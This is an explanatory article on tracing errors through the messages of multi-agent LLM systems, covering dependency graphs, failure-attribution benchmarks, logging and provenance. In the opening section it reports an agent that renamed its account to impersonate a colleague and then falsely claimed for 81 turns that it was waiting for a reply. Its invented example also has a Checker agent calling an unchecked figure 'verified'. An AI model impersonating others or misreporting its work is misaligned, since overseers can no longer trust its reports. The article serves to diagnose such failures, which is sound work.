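# Tracing error propagation through the messages between AI agents

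## The problem, the terms and a worked example

Graph-based error tracing is a method for finding where a mistake entered a system of cooperating AI agents and how it reached the final result. An investigator links each message or tool result in the record of a failed run to the later outputs that used it, then follows the links back from the failure. The method is part of the wider task of working out which agent and which step caused a failure without a human reading the whole log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) named this task automated failure attribution.

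A language model produces text in response to text. An agent is a language model together with software that gives it instructions, lets it call tools such as a web search or a code interpreter, and adds the results to the model's next input. In a multi-agent system, several agents with different roles work on one task. They may all run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, their tools and the messages they get.

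The agents exchange messages mostly in ordinary language. When one agent finishes its turn, the software copies its output into the text that another agent's model will process, alongside that agent's instructions and any earlier messages it still holds. Which agents get a copy depends on the system's design. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator assigns work to agents that browse the web, open files, write code and run commands. Other systems put all the agents in one shared conversation. Zhang and colleagues assume that exactly one agent acts at each time step, and most later work on failure attribution keeps that assumption.

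Agents take turns, so a run has a clear order, but that order doesn't reliably show which steps depended on which. An agent acting at step 10 may draw on steps 3, 5 and 7 and ignore the rest. *GraphTracer* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent retrieves outdated data at step 2 and other agents process it correctly at steps 6, 9 and 13. The problem appears only at step 18, when an agent combining the results finds a contradiction. Someone reading the log from the end would blame step 18, even though the agent acting there was the only one to detect the problem.

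In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. These figures depend on how one language model, Claude, annotated the logs. The paper also cites a separate set of 1,794 annotated runs of coding agents, in which the first error tended to come early and its symptoms much later.

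In one reported run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Those turns look like patient waiting, and nothing in them explains the failure.

### A worked example

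The following run is invented. Six agents prepare a short market report, and each acts once.

| Step | Agent | What happens | Draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Searcher | Retrieves a report that correctly gives sales of 4.2 million units | – |
| s2 | Reader | Misreads the figure as 42 million and tells the Analyst and the Checker | s1 |
| s3 | Analyst | Builds a forecast on 42 million | s2 |
| s4 | Checker | Has seen only s2, and calls the figure "verified" | s2 |
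| s5 | Writer | Takes s3 and s4 for two independent sources | s3, s4 |
| s6 | Editor | Publishes the text | s5 |

The system also delivered the Searcher's report to the Writer, who did not use it.

Each row is a step, meaning one recorded action by one agent, such as a message, a tool call or a conclusion. The sequence of all the steps in one run is the trace. The last column defines a message dependency graph, whose nodes are steps and whose arrows run from each step to the later steps that drew on it. Here the arrows are s1→s2, s2→s3, s2→s4, s3→s5, s4→s5 and s5→s6. If the Reader spoke again, that would be a new node. The arrows therefore always point forward in time, and the graph has no loops even when the agents talk back and forth.

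There is no arrow from s1 to s5, although the Writer had the report. Delivery, reading and use of a message are easy to confuse. A message is delivered when the system sends it to an agent, read when it is in the text the agent's model processes, and used when it affects the output. A delivered message may go unread if the software shortens or drops old material to save space. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for the shared memory of agent teams, records these separately, with different link types for forwarding a message, reading it, deriving something from it and acting on it.

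The Writer received the correct figure, which could have exposed the error, but did not use it. An investigator who counted delivery as use would draw s1→s5 and mistakenly conclude that the Writer had weighed the correct figure against the wrong one. Such missed chances to catch an error seem to be common. In 72% of the failed runs in the study by Wang and colleagues, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

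### Origin, carrier, amplifier, symptom

The origin of an error is the step where wrong information first entered the run, which is s2 in the example. A search that followed the arrows back as far as they lead would end at the Searcher's step, s1, which is correct. A backward search therefore needs a way to judge each step's content as well as its position.

A carrier passes on an inherited error without changing its reach or apparent reliability. Suppose the Analyst's forecast is proportional to the sales figure. Then s3 is a carrier. The forecast is a new number, but it is wrong by the same factor of ten, goes to one further agent and gives no new reason to believe the sales figure was right.

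An amplifier is a step or link that makes an inherited error spread further, grow larger or look better supported. The Checker at s4 leaves the number unchanged but adds the word "verified" with no evidence beyond the message it was supposed to check, so a doubtful figure now looks confirmed. The Writer at s5 also amplifies the error by counting the forecast and the verification as two sources. The graph shows that both inputs lead back to s2, but to the Writer they look like agreement between two agents with different jobs.

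The symptom is the step where the failure becomes visible. Here that is s6, when the wrong figure appears in print, though the Editor may have done nothing wrong.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish the source of an error, its carriers and its symptom in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method labels each step by whether it introduces, passes on, transforms or corrects a deviation. The Checker does not fit neatly into that scheme because the figure stays the same at s4 but the reasons for believing it change, so a separate term for amplifiers is useful.

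### The decisive error

Benchmarks use a different target, the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Zhang and colleagues define it formally, with *Z*(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. For a mistake that agent *i* made at time *t*, τ′ is the run that results from replacing the mistake with a correct action and leaving everything before *t* unchanged. The pair (*i*, *t*) is decisive if *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0. Several pairs in the same run can meet this condition, and the decisive error is the one with the smallest *t*.

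In the example, the answer is s2, which is also the origin. The Checker might also have saved the run by opening the report at s4, but s4 comes later.

The step where an error originates is not always the decisive one, and how often the two differ depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues say that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Liao and colleagues let the rest of the run unfold from the corrected step. Suppose the Analyst makes a separate mistake at s3, such as using a wrong growth rate. Under the first wording, correcting s2 still fixes the run, because the later steps are corrected too. Under the second, the wrong growth rate remains and the published forecast is still false, so s2 is no longer decisive, although it is still where the 42 million came from. The second wording is closer to what an engineer could test with a replay,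 which means changing one step or message in a recorded run and rerunning it from there, for instance replacing s2 with "4.2 million" and letting s3 to s6 happen again.

A run can also have a decisive error without an origin in false information. Liao and colleagues discuss separately the runs in which agents repeat the same fruitless action until the run ends. The agents in such a run may not have said anything false, so there may be no wrong claim to trace back. They would have saved the run by deciding to try something else.

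### Where the method comes from

Programmers have traced wrong values backwards through dependency graphs since the 1980s. In *Dynamic Program Slicing*, Korel and Laski (1988) took a program that had produced a wrong value on a particular input and asked which of the executed instructions had influenced that value. They recorded the instructions in the order they ran and traced two relations backwards through the record. One links an instruction that sets a variable to a later instruction that uses the value, and the other links a test, such as an "if", to the instructions whose execution depends on it. The search collects the instructions that directly influenced the wrong value, then the instructions that influenced those, and stops when it finds nothing new. It also adds other occurrences of any instruction already collected, so that the result, called a slice, can run as a program. In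 their example, a sorting program runs on the numbers 2 and 4. The execution takes 15 steps, but the slice for the second number contains two statements, the input and the output, because the sort never changed that number.

*Dynamic Program Slicing* (Agrawal and Horgan, 1990) addresses a problem that also arises with agents. A statement inside a loop runs many times and may use values from different places each time. A graph with one node per statement merges these runs, so it includes statements that had no effect on the value being traced. The paper's dynamic dependence graph instead distinguishes the occurrences of a statement. A message dependency graph likewise needs a node for every step rather than one for every agent, because an agent that speaks five times may have been misled only once. Agrawal and Horgan also note in a footnote that a bug can be something missing, such as an absent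 "if", which one can discover only after finding the slice. The Checker's failure to open the report is a bug of this kind.

Error tracing also draws on data provenance, the study of where a piece of data came from and what happened to it on the way. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) recounts how database researchers distinguish where an output value originated, which source records justify its presence, and how transformations produced it. *PROV-DM* (2013), a general model for provenance records from the web standards body W3C, describes entities (such as a file or a figure), activities that use and generate entities, and agents that bear responsibility. It also warns that a chain of usage and generation is necessary for derivation but not sufficient. For example, an artist may mix some paint while making a picture and never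 put it on the canvas, in which case the picture does not derive from that paint. Similarly, the Searcher's report reached the Writer's inbox, but the Writer did not use it.

The third ancestor is distributed tracing, which engineers developed for web services. A single search request at Google could involve thousands of machines, and an engineer who saw a slow response could not easily tell which service was at fault. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's tracing system, which gave each unit of work an identifier and recorded the identifier of the unit that had called it. These identifiers linked the records of one request into a tree. Logging standards for agents descend from this work.

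The three lines of work give agent tracing a record of individual executions, identifiers that link the parts, and a backward search along dependencies. But several things that made the older methods dependable no longer hold when the messages are in natural language.

The largest loss is the record of what each step used. Korel and Laski could assume that instrumentation would list the variables each instruction read and wrote, but a language model processes its whole input at once and gives no such list. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) observes that traces record what agents did but leave implicit what each step relied on. It therefore sorts dependency links into those observed in the trace, those declared by added logging, and those inferred under an assumption. Korel and Laski also assumed that the input fixed the course of execution. A language model can answer differently when given the same text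 twice, so a replay may change for reasons unrelated to the correction.

Dapper stored the names of the procedures that services called on one another but, for privacy, none of the data that passed between them. That was enough to find slow services. With agents, the error is in the message text, so a trace without the text would show that the Reader wrote to the Analyst but would omit the 42 million. Dapper's tree also gives each unit of work only one parent, while the Writer's step has two inputs, and the record must keep both to show the amplification at s5.

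Finally, a message can persuade. An agent may treat a figure very differently if it is labelled "verified", whereas the label would not change what a program's next instruction does with a number in memory. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tracing methods, therefore separates influence from support, because a false item in memory can cause an action without justifying it. The arrow s4→s5 records influence, but the Checker's message gave the Writer no good reason to believe the figure.

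### The Who&When benchmark

Most tracing methods have been tested on Who&When, the benchmark Zhang and colleagues released with their paper. It contains the logs of 184 failed runs on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of realistic questions for AI assistants. Of these runs, 126 come from teams of agents that the CaptainAgent algorithm assembled to suit each question (98 on GAIA, 28 on AssistantBench). The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted team of agents (30 on GAIA, 28 on AssistantBench).

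Algorithm-generated logs have 5 to 10 steps and hand-crafted logs have 5 to 130, so a random guess at the step is right about 19% of the time for the generated logs and 4% for the hand-crafted ones. The generated teams ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and it is unclear how closely their mistakes resemble those of current agents.

Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labeling the failed runs. For each run, they named one responsible agent and one decisive step, and gave a reason in plain language. They marked between 15% and 30% of their own annotations as uncertain, settled those by discussion, and then checked one another's work. A method's agent accuracy is the share of failed runs in which it names the annotated agent, and its step accuracy is the share in which it names the annotated step. Naming the right step is much harder than naming the right agent. The original paper's best figures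 were 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps.

The labels record expert judgement about what a correction would have done, and the annotation procedure did not include rerunning corrected runs. The written guideline also did not exactly match the formal definition. It told annotators to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake and then pick one of that agent's steps. In the invented run, an annotator who thought a false "verified" was worse than a misread decimal point would choose the Checker and label s4, but the definition gives s2.

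Something similar may explain a finding by Wang and colleagues, who compared their error origins with the human labels in 88 Who&When runs and found that the origin came earlier in 37. They consider an earlier origin compatible with the label because the two are answers to different questions. The questions do differ, but an early error that led to the failure should usually pass the correction test too, which would make it the decisive step. Some of the 37 runs probably have several sufficient causes. In others, the gap may come from the guideline or from mistakes by the model that located the origins.

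Experts often disagree about which step caused a failure when they are not required to reach a consensus. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that keeps each annotator's view. Of the steps that at least one annotator marked as causing a failure, only 16.2% were marked by all three annotators, and 56.1% were marked by just one. A method that misses the Who&When label may therefore still have found a step that a competent reader would blame.

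Wang and colleagues searched the text of the logs and found that 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In those runs, the last link before the symptom leads to the software, and a label that must name an agent cannot record that.

Who&When also has no labels for arrows, carriers or amplifiers. A method could score perfectly on a run like the invented one by answering "Reader, s2", without explaining how the Checker and the Writer made a misread number look as if it had been confirmed twice.

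## What the log must record

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote, but not the input its model received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the benchmark's failed runs and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone. An investigator needs a fuller record to build a message dependency graph and test a suspected origin of the error.

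| What to record | Tracing question that fails without it |
|---|---|
| Identifiers for the run, step, message and sender | Which of an agent's several messages carried the error? |
| Recipients and time of delivery | Which agents could the error have reached? |
| Exact text in the model's context at each call | Did the agent read the error, or the evidence against it? |
| Tool inputs and results | Did a tool return wrong information, or did an agent misread a correct result? |
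| Reads and writes of shared memory, with version numbers | Which version of a changing note did the agent read? |
| Model version, sampling settings, instructions and tool list | Can anyone rerun the step under the same conditions? |

The software that runs the agents should assign the identifiers, because names in the message text are unreliable. In the run where an agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", a log that took names from the text could have attributed its messages to a colleague. Each message also needs its own identifier, separate from the identifier of the step that produced it, because one step may send different messages to different agents. If forwarded copies keep the original identifier, an investigator can tell one claim repeated three times from three separate claims.

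The list of recipients shows the farthest an error could have spread through messages, but not what each agent read. The software may drop old messages, replace them with a summary, or fetch only the passages that a search ranks as relevant. Any of these can remove the evidence that would have exposed an error. If a summary reduces the Searcher's report to "sales data found", the Writer never sees 4.2 million, and it would be a mistake to blame the Writer for ignoring that figure. The summary is also a step with its own inputs, and it can introduce errors.

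The safest place to record the context is the last point before it reaches the model. Chen and colleagues put a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between each agent system and the model provider. It copied every request and response without changes to the agents. A proxy captures less when the provider stores the conversation, as some services do, because a request may then contain only the newest message and a conversation identifier.

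The log must also record the tool results themselves. A web address is not enough, because the page may change before somebody investigates. Roughly half of the failures in the runs that Chen and colleagues collected came from agents that browse the web, edit code or otherwise deal with outside systems.

Version numbers matter when agents share notes or files. Suppose the Reader writes 42 million in a shared sales note, and another agent corrects it to 4.2 million while the Analyst is at work. If the log records only that the Analyst read the note, it doesn't show whether the Analyst inherited the error or made a new one. If the log records that the Analyst read version 1, it shows that the error was inherited.

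Sampling settings control how randomly a model chooses its words. The most familiar setting is temperature. Raising it gives more varied answers. Some providers also accept a seed, a number that starts the random choices from the same point each time. To replay a run, an investigator needs these settings and the exact model version, since a provider may change which model a general name refers to.

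### The example with only outputs logged

If the log of the market-report run held only what the agents wrote, it would show the Searcher saying it had found a report, the Reader giving sales of 42 million, the Analyst giving a forecast, the Checker writing "verified", the Writer submitting a draft and the Editor publishing it.

The log doesn't contain the figure of 4.2 million because it appeared in the report that the search tool returned, not in anything the Searcher wrote. An investigator who knows the true figure can see that 42 million is wrong, but can't tell from the log whether the report was wrong, the Searcher fetched the wrong report, or the Reader misread the right one.

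The word "verified" causes more trouble. If the log omits the Checker's input, the investigator can't tell that the Checker saw only the Reader's message, and may repeat the Writer's mistake of treating the word as an independent check. The investigator might even think "verified" refers to the forecast, which comes just before it in the log.

The log also doesn't show why the Writer didn't use the report. If the software dropped the report before the Writer's model ran, a developer should change how the system shortens its history. If the report was in the context and the Writer didn't use it, the developer should look at the Writer's instructions or its model.

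Six steps in a fixed order allow 15 forward arrows, one for each pair, and the output-only log can't rule out any of them. If the log also recorded each step's inputs, at most seven would remain: the six real arrows and s1→s5. Ruling out s1→s5 requires evidence that s5 didn't use s1's output, and records of whether s5 received or read that output don't provide it.

### Order when agents work in parallel

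When agents take turns, step numbers are enough to show their order. When they work in parallel, timestamps can give the wrong order because clocks on different machines can disagree. Even with accurate clocks, a message can have an earlier timestamp than an answer it could not have affected, because it arrived after the model had started producing that answer. The log should therefore record both when each model call starts, which is when its input becomes fixed, and when it ends.

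In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined an ordering that does not depend on clocks. He called the relation "happened before". Writing *a* ≺ *b* for "*a* happened before *b*", the relation holds in these cases and no others:

- *a* and *b* are events in the same agent, and *a* comes first.
- *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is its receipt.
- There is an event *c* such that *a* ≺ *c* and *c* ≺ *b*.

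Events *a* and *b* are concurrent if neither *a* ≺ *b* nor *b* ≺ *a* holds. For tracing, the receipt of a message should be the start of the first model call whose context includes it, since the message cannot affect the model's output before then.

Vector clocks, which Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern developed independently in the late 1980s, let an investigator read this relation directly from the log. Every agent keeps a list of counters, one for each agent, all starting at zero. An agent adds 1 to its own counter at each event and attaches the whole list to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it keeps the larger number in each position of the attached list and its own, then adds 1 to its own counter. Event *a* happened before event *b* exactly when no number in *a*'s list is larger than the corresponding number in *b*'s list and at least one is smaller.

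Take the Reader and the Checker, now working in parallel on two machines. The Checker's clock runs four seconds slow.

| Event | Local clock | Vector clock (Reader, Checker) |
|---|---|---|
| r1: Reader misreads the figure as 42 million | 10:00:01 | (1, 0) |
| r2: Reader sends the figure to the Checker | 10:00:05 | (2, 0) |
| c1: Checker makes its own guess of 40 million | 10:00:00 | (0, 1) |
| c2: Checker receives the Reader's message | 10:00:02 | (2, 2) |
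| c3: Checker writes "verified" | 10:00:04 | (2, 3) |

At c2 the Checker holds (0, 1) and the message carries (2, 0). Taking the larger number in each position gives (2, 1), and adding 1 to the Checker's own count for the receipt gives (2, 2).

An investigator who sorted the log by local clock would see "verified" a second before the Reader sends the message, and would wrongly rule out the message as a source. The vector clocks give the right order, r1 ≺ c3, because (1, 0) is no larger than (2, 3) in either position. The Checker's guess (c1) and the Reader's misreading (r1) are concurrent, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) are each larger in one position. Neither could have influenced the other through a message, so the guess could not have suggested 42 million that way, even though the local clocks put it first.

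This ordering shows only that one step could have influenced another. The relation r1 ≺ c3 means that the misreading could have affected the word "verified", but the Checker might have received the message and ignored it. When agents take turns in one shared conversation, each step precedes every later step under ≺, so the relation permits all 15 arrows in the six-step example.

Vector clocks are more useful for ruling out causal links than for confirming them, but they can rule a link out only if the log covers every channel. If agents exchange information through a shared file, the log has to treat writing a version as sending a message and reading that version as receiving it. Concurrent agents can make the same mistake without any contact, for example because they run on the same model or consult the same faulty source.

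### How much the inputs help

Chen and colleagues measured how a fuller log affects failure attribution. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems. Of these, 85 are from CaptainAgent and 91 from Magentic-One, all on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench. The other 44 are from SWE-Agent, a single agent that fixes software bugs. The labels for those runs name a part of the agent's software, such as planning or tool use, instead of a separate agent. Each trace includes the full input and output of every step, the available tool logs, the agents' instructions, and the system's design and code, and comes with a working copy of the system.

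Three annotators labelled the runs. Before they discussed the uncertain cases, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

TraceElephant's step labels differ slightly in meaning from those in Who&When. Chen and colleagues label the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, they consider the run recoverable until that agent misses it. In the invented run, the label would therefore fall on the Checker at s4, whereas under the definition by Zhang and colleagues it falls on the Reader at s2. Step accuracy on TraceElephant thus imperfectly measures how often a method finds the origin of an error.

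The following results are for a method in which GPT-4o looks up individual steps as it needs them.

| What the method received | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and run description | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs, inputs and run description | 66% | 30% |
| All of these, plus replay | 67% | 33% |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 76% is the relative increase in step accuracy from 17% to 30%, a gain of 13 percentage points. Inputs alone add 6 points and the run description alone adds 2, so the two add more together than the sum of their separate gains. This is probably because an agent's input is easier to judge when one knows what the agent was supposed to do with it. The run description also takes little storage, since it is stored only once per run.

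The output records include tool logs, so the comparison does not measure how much is lost by leaving out tool results. The loss could be large in a case like the misread sales report.

Replay raises step accuracy by another 3 points, or about seven runs out of 220. The method changes the input of a suspected step and checks whether the next three steps improve. In all of these tests, it was also given the correct answer to the task, or the test results for a software fix. Without the answer or test results, step accuracy was 26.1% from the full trace and 27.6% with replay.

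Early errors were hard to find even with full logs. For Magentic-One, step accuracy was 52% when the labelled step fell in the last third of the run, but 8% when it fell in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan or a wrong assumption may show no effect until much later, while late failures often leave a visible contradiction or a crash.

A newer model than GPT-4o might infer more from the outputs or make better use of the inputs. The experiment also included no graph-based method. Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce GraphTracer and three other published methods, could not match the reported results, and left them out.

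Even these traces lack the message identifiers that a dependency graph needs. They store each input as text, so an investigator has to match passages to find out which earlier step supplied them. The benchmark doesn't label these links either. In their survey of provenance research, Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the complete chain from source to final output.

### What current tools record

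OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for monitoring software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and usually a parent, the operation that called it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, and for the conversation, temperature and seed. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, for example "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613". According to the conventions, reusing a seed makes the same result more likely but does not guarantee it.

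The agent conventions also define a field for all the messages sent to the model, in order. This is almost exactly the record tracing needs of what an agent read, although the logging software may shorten it. But the field is optional, as are those for the agent's instructions and tool list. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also makes tool arguments and results optional, and recommends leaving out instructions, inputs and outputs by default. A default log therefore omits the text that would contain the error, as Dapper's does.

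Even with every option turned on, the log would have gaps. In the version that OpenTelemetry published before it moved the conventions to a separate repository, the agent fields include no link from a message in one agent's context to the step that wrote it. They identify a data source but not which version of an item an agent read from it. Parent spans, as in Dapper, record which operation called a step, not which messages the step used. OpenTelemetry's general format allows additional links between spans, so developers could add the missing ones themselves.

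The conventions are still provisional. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a new repository in June 2026, and that the repository had no official release by 21 August. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reported on 4 December that everything in the repository was still labelled "Development", which means that field names can change. Content capture was still off by default.

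Companies are adopting the format anyway. In October 2026, Anthropic began a public beta that exports traces from its developer platform in OpenTelemetry's format (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). Adapting each new agent framework takes "substantial engineering time", according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), which describes a trial in which AI agents do much of the work and engineers review it.

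Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and compared 16 approaches to logging. Research systems widely record individual model and tool calls, but they too capture communication between agents less consistently. For each exchange, the log must record what happened at each end, who took part, and how the two ends connect.

The survey also contrasts logging from inside the agent software with logging from outside it. Internal logs can show which agent is acting and why, but they cover only the operations that developers have set up to be logged. AgentSight works from outside, monitoring a program's encrypted traffic with the model and its effects on the operating system. It can catch activity that the agent's own log omits, but somebody has to work out which agent and which step each event belongs to. Few of the approaches combine internal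 and external logging.

Developers often have to reconstruct the missing structure by reading traces. *AgentGraph* (Wu, Cho and colleagues) automates this by having a language model turn a trace into a graph. The software attaches the supporting log lines to every node and link so that a user can check each one, but it cannot recover an input that nobody logged.

### The record-keeping duty in the EU AI Act

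Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, help monitor the system after it goes on the market, and help the organisation using it oversee its operation. Other articles require providers and users to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

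For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, Article 12 lists minimum contents, including the time of each use and the input that led to a match. The article is less specific about other high-risk systems and does not mention messages between agents or the text in a model's context. A provider might therefore comply while keeping a log that lacks the detail needed to trace errors. Many agent teams, including one that writes market reports, would normally fall outside the high-risk category.

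The duty does not apply yet. The EU has amended the Act, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the date for high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 12 (in section 2). For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

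### Storage and privacy

OpenTelemetry gives three reasons for leaving message content out by default: storage costs, legal requirements, and the need to give some people access to operational data and others access to user data. It doesn't estimate the storage costs, but simple arithmetic shows where they come from.

Agent software often sends the whole conversation to the model again at every call. If each call adds 500 tokens (word fragments), a run of 30 calls, close to the average for Magentic-One in TraceElephant, produces 15,000 tokens of output. The second call receives 500 tokens of earlier conversation, the third 1,000, and so on up to 14,500 for the last, for a total of 217,500 tokens of input. At about four characters per token, a million such runs would produce 60 gigabytes of outputs and 870 gigabytes of inputs before compression. Doubling the length of a run doubles the outputs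 but roughly quadruples the inputs.

Most of that input is repetition. A system can store each message once and record, for every call, an ordered list of the identifiers of the messages in its context. For the 30-call run, the log would then hold 15,000 tokens of text and 435 identifiers, and the lists would also show which earlier messages each agent read. If the software shortens or rewrites a message, the new version needs its own identifier and a pointer to the original. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing content separately and recording references to it in the spans, though its guidance did not yet define a common format for those references.

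Separate storage also allows tighter access rules. A full log needs them because contexts can contain anything that users, documents and tools have supplied. People may misjudge how sensitive the log is if they look only at the final output. In their survey of agent logging, Wang and colleagues describe AgentLeak, a study that found that private information can pass between agents without appearing in the final answer.

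Chen and colleagues avoided most of the problem by using public benchmark tasks and a browser with no personal history. They then filtered out local file paths and possible personal identifiers, and inspected every trace by hand before release. A company that logs real customers' runs cannot choose harmless tasks, and inspecting a million runs by hand would be impractical.

Chen and colleagues also suggest replacing sensitive text with redacted versions or hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Identical texts give identical codes, so hashes could show that the Analyst and the Checker received the same message from the Reader. But "4.2 million" and "42 million" would become unrelated codes, and nobody could see that the Reader had lost a decimal point. Removing names and keeping figures would leave that error visible, but it would hide the cause of the Alex Turner failure unless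 the filter replaced each name with a consistent substitute.

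## Deciding which output drew on which message

An investigator could still draw the false arrow s1→s5 in the market-report run even with every agent's inputs logged, because logging the inputs doesn't reveal which parts a language model used. The investigator has to decide for each pair of steps whether to draw an arrow (also called an edge), and each method of deciding has its own typical error.

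### Three grades of evidence

Zhao separates execution edges, which record who acted and who took over next, from dependency edges, which record what each step relied on. Execution edges come directly from the trace. Each dependency edge gets one of three grades, based on the evidence for it.

| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | The trace shows both steps using the same resource | One step saves a file and a later step opens it |
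| Declared | Added logging records a read or write that the ordinary trace omits | The software notes that the Analyst read version 1 of the sales note |
| Inferred | Nothing recorded an access, so the investigator applies a stated assumption | Each step used every earlier step |

The grade describes where the evidence for an edge came from, not how likely the edge is to be right. As Zhao points out, even an observed edge shows only that two steps had access to the same resource, and the later step may not have used what was there. If the trace shows the Searcher's report in the Writer's input, s1→s5 counts as observed, although the Writer didn't use the report. More logging wouldn't remove the edge, because the log would correctly show that the Writer had read the report.

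Two observed graphs can also use different rules for linking steps. Zhao built graphs from τ-bench and τ²-bench, two benchmarks in which agents use a database to handle customers' requests. The τ-bench traces don't show which lookup a database change relied on, so the paper links each change to every earlier lookup. In τ²-bench, it links a step to the most recent earlier step that produced an identifier the step uses, such as an order number. For coding and web-browsing agents, it links each access to the previous access to the same file or page.

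Suppose an agent looks up a customer, an order and the refund policy, and then issues a refund. Under the τ-bench rule, the refund depends on all three lookups, even if one was irrelevant. Under the τ²-bench rule, the refund depends only on the lookup that supplied the order number, so the rule leaves out the refund policy, which may have been the agent's reason for issuing the refund.

The typical τ-bench edge spanned 14.5 steps and the typical τ²-bench edge 3.5. The tasks and models also differed, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the rules. Anyone comparing two graphs needs to know which rule produced each.

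Declared edges have had little testing. Zhao knows of no benchmark that combines logged reads and writes with labels for the faulty step. The closest experiment in Zhao's paper used workflow diagrams, which show how agents should pass work but not which earlier result a step used. In one group, 74 of 1,051 diagrams contained loops, which cannot occur in a graph of steps ordered by time.

### Assuming that each step used everything before it

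When a log doesn't record reads, the simplest assumption is that every step used all the earlier ones. This full-history assumption has some appeal because the resulting graph can't miss a true edge.

The trouble is that the graph depends only on the length of the run. The first step has no earlier steps to draw on, the second has one, the third has two, and step *n* has *n* − 1. The total number of edges is

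0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1) = *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

Every 30-step run therefore gets the same 435 edges, whether it succeeded or failed. Step *k* always has *k* − 1 incoming edges and *n* − *k* outgoing ones, and the longest path always has *n* − 1 edges. Any measurement of the graph depends only on the length of the run or a step's position in it.

The market-report example shows what an investigator loses.

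| Edges drawn for | Number of edges | Inputs to the Checker (s4) | Inputs to the Writer (s5) | Routes from s2 to s6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every earlier step | 15 | s1, s2, s3 | s1, s2, s3, s4 | 8 |
| Every delivered message | 7 | s2 | s1, s3, s4 | 2 |
| Every message used | 6 | s2 | s3, s4 | 2 |

In all three graphs, following the edges back from s6 leads to every earlier step, but the graphs differ in how the error seems to have travelled. In the 15-edge graph, the Checker appears to have examined the correct report and the forecast before writing "verified". In the seven-edge graph, the Checker's input is right, but the false edge s1→s5 remains. Only the six-edge graph shows that the Writer based its whole case on the Reader's message, which arrived by two routes.

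A graph with fewer edges isn't necessarily more accurate. Zhao measures how close a graph is to full history by dividing its number of edges by *n*(*n* − 1)/2, where *n* is the number of steps. The full-history graph scores 1, and the typical observed graph in the paper's six collections of runs scored between 0.001 and 0.018. But a chain that links each step to the next has *n* − 1 edges and scores 2/*n*, which is also low for a long run, even though its edges, like those of the full-history graph, depend only on the run's length. In the market-report run, the chain would have five edges. Four would be correct, but s3→s4 would be false, and the chain would miss s2→s4 and s3→s5.

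Who&When has this problem because its logs omit the agents' inputs. Zhao applied the full-history assumption, that each step drew on every earlier message, to the benchmark's 126 algorithm-generated runs. Ranking the steps by number of incoming edges then gave exactly the same result as ranking them by position. A useful dependency graph for those runs therefore has to come from the content of the messages.

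### Matching requests to replies

Some links follow from how the software works. For example, a search result depends on the search request that produced it, whatever the result contains. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recovers such links from the trace. A language model first studies the roles, formats and patterns of the messages and writes matching rules. A rule might pair a tool request with its result, or an orchestrator's instruction with the step that carries it out. An ordinary program then applies the rules to the whole trace.

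If several requests are open at once, the rule also needs a pairing order. "First in, first out" assigns the first reply to the oldest open request. "Last in, first out" assigns it to the newest, which suits nested work, where an agent delegates part of its task to another agent and gets the result back before finishing its own work. DeFA can also pair a request with the next matching message or with all matching messages.

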